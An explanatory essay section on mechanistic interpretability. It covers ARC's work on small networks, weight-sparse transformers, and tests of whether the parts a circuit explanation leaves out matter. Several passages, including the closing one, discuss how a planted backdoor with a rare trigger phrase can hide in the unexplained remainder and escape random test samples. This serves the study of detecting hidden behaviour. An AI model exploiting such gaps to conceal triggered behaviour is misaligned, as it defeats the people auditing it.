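The modular-addition network has hundreds of times as many parameters as the smaller one, so size alone does not explain why the smaller one is harder. Modular addition has a neat mathematical solution, and most of the trained network follows it closely. Nanda and colleagues also had a different goal. They identified the network's algorithm and showed that the rest of the network was unnecessary, but did not try to deduce its accuracy from its weights.

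### Progress since January 2026

Volunteers have since described more of the 432-parameter network, including some patterns in how its neurons respond. Deducing such patterns from the weights, instead of observing them while the network runs, is the hard part.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a network with random weights by carrying an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer, without running any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth as much. It is also better at estimating the probability of rare events, which may never appear in a sample.

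This does not yet help with trained networks. The method assumes that signals stay close to a bell-shaped distribution, and training can create the kinds of structure it ignores. ARC adds that the method breaks down as networks get deeper, and has set up a public contest to improve the method. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used random networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, and closed on 17 October 2026.

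*Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026), a paper by other researchers, simplified the weights of trained two-neuron networks for logic tasks, and the simplified networks passed the same stress tests. One of them has 16 parameters, so this work does not go beyond the size ARC had already reached.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) suggests that whether a network can be explained can depend more on what it has learned than on its size. The researchers trained small transformers on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tried to translate them into short programs. They succeeded with most of the networks that also worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens, but could not translate those that failed on the longer inputs, even though the two groups were similar in size. This may be because a network that has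 learned a general rule has a shorter explanation.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that every such behaviour has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding one is tractable. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

### Training networks to be easier to explain

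Another approach is to change the network instead of the explanation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one calculation over many neurons.

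The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. As the first section described, the circuits passed both tests (keeping only the circuit and deleting only the circuit). They were also about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, dense networks with the same overall prediction error.

The circuit that closes quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections its main components have. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, so this account explains one behaviour completely but does not fully explain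 the components that produce it.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the network closes the list twice if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that stray opening brackets in a comment would make the network close a simple list twice, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average until the network closed it only once. Both predictions were right, and the second also held for dense networks of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because the failures occurred on inputs outside the original task. The account still leaves out 59 minor components, which have over four times as many connections as the six it describes.

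Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network can improve both, but the researchers have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day's work.

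Explaining a whole network of this kind would mean accounting for every nonzero weight, across everything the network does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a step towards this by trying to interpret weights one at a time. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense networks. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. This is reasonable, but it makes the interpretable share of all weights a poor measure of progress, because in the sparsest of Gao and colleagues' networks that share would be 99.9 per cent before any nonzero weight had been explained.

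## What would show that the unexplained part matters?

Nearly every explanation described so far leaves something out, and researchers disagree about whether the remainder matters. Some think it is mostly noise, or parts of the network used for other tasks. A language model does thousands of things, so most of its parts should have little to do with completing a sentence about Mary and John. Others point out that explanation scores are averages, which can hide rare inputs on which the network behaves quite differently. For example, someone may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase.

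### One input in 10,000

Suppose a circuit and its network both have a logit difference of 4 on 9,999 of 10,000 sentences. On the last sentence, which contains a rare phrase, the network gives the wrong name the higher logit, so its difference is −4, while the circuit's is still 4. The average is 3.9992 for the network and 4 for the circuit, so the circuit appears to explain the behaviour perfectly, with a share of 100.02 per cent.

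Loss recovered has the same weakness. Suppose the baseline's loss is 1 higher than the network's and the explanation's loss is 0.001 higher, so the explanation recovers 99.9 per cent. The missing 0.001 hardly matters if it is spread evenly over all inputs, but it might come entirely from one input in 10,000 on which the loss is 10 higher. On that input, the explanation gives the actual next word a probability about 22,000 times lower than the network does.

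A test set must be very large to include rare cases reliably. If a case occurs once in 10,000 sentences, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes about 30,000 sentences to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. If the templates cannot produce the rare phrase, a larger test set will not include it either.

A very high score seems to be a good reason to trust an explanation of a model's common behaviours. Anyone who could explain 99.9 per cent of a language model's loss in terms people understand would have to understand most of what the model learned in training, including anything it does often. But a behaviour with a rare trigger could still be in the unexplained 0.1 per cent.

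### Searching for the worst disagreement

One test is to look for the inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits. For each task, it used 1,000 sentences, plus 1,000 others to supply replacement signals for everything outside the circuit. It ran the circuit on all million pairings and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's prediction and the intact network's.

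If the circuit fails on certain sentences no matter what replaces the rest of the network's activity, the rest of the network probably does something important on those sentences. If the worst cases are not much worse than the average, or occur with only one type of replacement, the search for them gives little reason to worry about the unexplained part.

The researchers first took replacements from any sentence. As a control, they then used matched replacements, which keep details such as the place and the object the same as in the original sentence.

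| Circuit | Replacements | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect objects | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The control supports the Greater-Than circuit. The circuit disagreed most with the network when spans that began late in a century, such as in 1694, were paired with replacements from spans that began in a year ending in 01. Its top prediction was still the same year as the network's in all ten of the worst pairings. With matched replacements, the disagreement almost disappeared.

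The indirect-object circuit, by contrast, made clear mistakes even with matched replacements. With unmatched replacements, its top prediction was "them" in eight of the ten worst pairings. The replacement probably caused most of these failures, because "them" is a natural ending for a three-name sentence such as "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". Matching removed these failures from the ten worst pairings, but in all ten that took their place, the network predicted the recipient and the circuit predicted the giver. When Jacob gave Stephen a necklace, for example, the circuit predicted "Jacob".

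This is fairly good evidence that the circuit lacks something the network uses, though the replacements may still be part of the cause. In four of those ten pairings, the replacement sentence shared a name with the original, which should be uncommon if the names are random. Running each bad sentence with many different replacements and counting only the failures that persist would be a stronger control.

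The researchers speculate that parts outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic, because results were especially bad for "kiss" and "necklace". But four of the ten worst unmatched pairings involved a basketball, so "romantic" may not be the right description.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi show how easily such a pattern can mislead. Most of the network's mistakes in their study involved "the keys", and one dictionary feature, labelled as representing cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones. If this feature had been interfering with the task, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy on the 45 sentences about keys fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. In four of five random draws of the sentences, a different feature was the best predictor of failure.

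Any such search should rank the inputs by a distance such as KL divergence, not by the share explained, which Wu and colleagues also consider misleading when the network is almost undecided. It also needs enough samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence, using the sample's 99.5th percentile as the limit. A similar limit on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 per cent confidence, takes 31,236 samples. Their million pairings contain only 1,000 different test sentences, so they provide little evidence about anything as rare as one sentence in 10,000.

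### Rewording the task

A second test is to run the circuit on other versions of the same task, because searching within the original templates cannot find failures that depend on different wording. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluating circuits, includes paraphrases and added distractions, which should leave the answer unchanged, and swaps of names or roles, which should change it. It reports a result for each variant because an average could hide a failure on one of them.

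Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a large version of this test. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people in the sentence instead of two, or with single letters instead of names. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's edges, then tested that circuit on other variants of the same task. They did this in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

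The control is the circuit found on the new variant itself. It is the same size as the transferred circuit and undergoes the same kind of ablation, so general damage should affect both. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit did worse than the control by more than the random variation between test samples.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
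|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In an entity-binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must say what a particular box contains. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

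The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Some of the failures may also be small, because a failure only has to exceed the noise to be counted. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because a circuit for a harder version of the task may contain everything that an easier version needs, or two separate mechanisms may overlap.

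Even a one-way failure means that the circuit lacks something the model uses on other versions of the task. This is an objection to the claim that the circuit explains indirect object identification in general, but not to the narrower claim that it explains the original sentences.

### Predicting the network's mistakes

An explanation should also predict where the network will go wrong. This test has an advantage over the others because the experimenter changes only the input, so there is no ablation damage to rule out.

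In the test described earlier, Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary" as well as "John". GPT-2 small's error rate rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, and its average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. A control with an extra mention of "John" instead showed that the added text alone did not cause these changes.

The prediction was right about the direction of the effect but not its size. If the network discarded every repeated name, it would have none left to choose from and should do no better than chance. Instead, it preferred the right name about 77 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why these sentences affect the network this way. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads, which normally attend to the second "John", also attend to the second "Mary", a behaviour their analysis did not cover.

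In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit as well as the network on these sentences. The table gives average logit differences. The last column is for the circuit after the researchers restored some connections that the original explanation left out.

| Times "Mary" occurs | Network | Original circuit | Circuit with restored connections |
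|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

When "Mary" occurs three times, the circuit scores 2.6 times as high as the network it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. In the original circuit, the heads that detect duplicates receive information only from the second "John", because no other word was repeated in the original sentences. The ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" has also been repeated. That signal lowers the full network's score, and without it the circuit always suppresses "John" and gets the right answer.

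Here the unexplained part mattered, because the missing connections carry information that the network uses on these sentences. The ablation also distorted the result, because deleting those connections made the circuit look much better than the network. The researchers separated the two effects by restoring connections from one word at a time. When "Mary" occurred twice, restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit to 77 per cent of the network's score. Restoring those from the first "Mary" made little difference, and restoring those from other words moved the circuit further from the network's score. When "Mary" occurred three times, restoring 20 connections brought the circuit to 79 per cent.

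All 26 heads do the same jobs on the new sentences, and Nainani and colleagues conclude from this that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Their conclusion holds for the list of heads, but the list of connections was incomplete and the three-step algorithm was wrong about these sentences. They also found part of what the algorithm lacks. The network does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, and head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, which may help the network decide between two repeated names.

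This case also shows why researchers should compare a circuit with the network on every variant, and not only with the circuit's own earlier score. The circuit's logit difference barely changed between the first row and the last, from 3.12 to 3.17, so the circuit would seem very robust by that score alone, but the network's logit difference fell by almost two-thirds.

### Running the remainder alone

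When a behaviour survives the removal of its circuit, this suggests that the circuit left out a mechanism, as with the backup name movers. If the rest of the network does no better than chance, researchers usually conclude that the circuit was necessary and that nothing else important remains.

An experiment in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second part of that conclusion does not follow. The researchers trained a search to find a circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, then trained it again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289, with only 96 in common. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one every time. Yet when the researchers removed the first circuit, the rest of the network was right only 46 per cent of the time,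 no better than guessing between two names, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's edges.

The 96 shared edges may include some that every route needs. The search also favoured circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the network unable to do the task, so the low score partly results from the selection method. Either way, the rest of the network can fail completely and still contain most of a second working circuit.

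Chen and colleagues believe that such circuits are all active in normal operation. Their experiments don't show this, because a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero may be doing something that the intact network never does. They also found a three-edge circuit that scores the right name above the wrong one 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a type of head that normally lowers the score of the right answer.

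Zeroing probably changes what the head does. Its queries and keys receive nothing about the sentence, so it should attend equally to every word so far and lower each name's score according to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, so its score falls further, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the three edges produce the right answer through a mechanism that depends on the ablation. Running the same search on a network with random weights would be a useful control, since it would show how often the search can build a working circuit from parts that never learned the task.

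Removing any one of these edges from the intact network left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. If the edges formed a simple chain, removing one should do as much harm as removing all three. A score well below 50 per cent also means the damaged network tends to choose the wrong name, so the ablation has pushed it towards a particular answer as well as removing information.

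Tests of the remainder therefore need several comparisons. One compares the remainder's score with the scores of random circuits, because a useless circuit does not always score zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the remainder scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of exam-style questions, about the same as randomly built circuits. Another compares removing the circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and type. If removing the random set does as much harm, the failure reflects general damage.

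Li and Subramani added a harder comparison by removing a circuit that belongs to a different task. They found circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a matched random set. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a different search method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so removing any one circuit took out layers that many tasks use.

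This complicates the view that the remainder belongs to other tasks, since much of the circuit belongs to them too. It also means that a remainder's failure at one task is informative only if it can still do others. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task but less consistent across examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example.

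Even with all these controls, detecting a backup that is inactive until the main heads fail requires the two-stage removal used in conditional co-ablation. For the part of an activation that a dictionary misses, the corresponding control is to move the activation the same distance towards another real activation.

### Planting a second mechanism

The tests so far look for a second mechanism that may not exist. If researchers plant one themselves, they know it is there and can check whether the explanation's score reveals it.

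Rai and colleagues did this by searching for a single circuit in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a data set that mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding, equally. They had first confirmed that the two tasks depend on different circuits. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
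|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Its scores do not show that it combines two mechanisms, but its edges do. Of these, 28 per cent also appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. A researcher who did not know about the mixture would have had no separate circuits to compare it with.

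Grouping the examples before the search can help. Rai and colleagues estimated which edges mattered for each example, then grouped the examples by similarity without using the task labels. In all three mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. Within a single task, the method also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, its groups did not consistently reveal more than random groups, so it seems to detect large differences better than small ones.

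An equal mixture is also the easiest case for search methods, because they average each edge's importance over all the examples. If an edge has an importance of 1 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its average is 0.0001, and the search will almost certainly leave it out. The rare mechanism then ends up in the remainder, and the loss is not visible in the average score.

A better experiment would train two copies of a network, one with a rare second rule and one without, and score the same kind of circuit in both. Ablation damage should be similar in the two copies, so any consistent difference in score would come from the second rule. If the score stayed the same no matter how important the rule was, a high score on an ordinary network would not be evidence that it lacks such a rule. Comparing circuits can reveal more than a single score. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small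 transformers on two rules and distinguished the rules by comparing the circuits for each, but they already knew which inputs followed which rule.

Researchers can also use planted mechanisms to find out which ablation method to trust, as Geng and colleagues did when they compared zero ablation with resampling on small networks with known circuits.

### Good enough for what?

A common and fair reply is that no explanation is complete, and that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose. Engineers often use approximate models. Someone who wants to know roughly how GPT-2 small chooses between two names still learns a great deal from the 26 heads, even though that account fails on repeated names.

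But given this reply, the person making the claim has to state the purpose and then run a test that suits it. An average score is enough for a description of average behaviour on 15 templates. Someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on new sentences needs to test reworded versions and predict the results in advance, including the size of the effects. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting a circuit needs to check that the behaviour is gone and that the network can still do other tasks.

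Ruling out a rare behaviour is the most demanding purpose. The researcher has to state how severe a failure must be to matter and how often such failures can be tolerated. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that they occur on fewer than one input in 10,000, the researcher has to test about 30,000 independent inputs and find no failures. Those inputs also have to resemble the ones the network will receive in use. If someone may have planted a trigger, no random sample is large enough, because that person can choose a phrase that the sample is very unlikely to contain.
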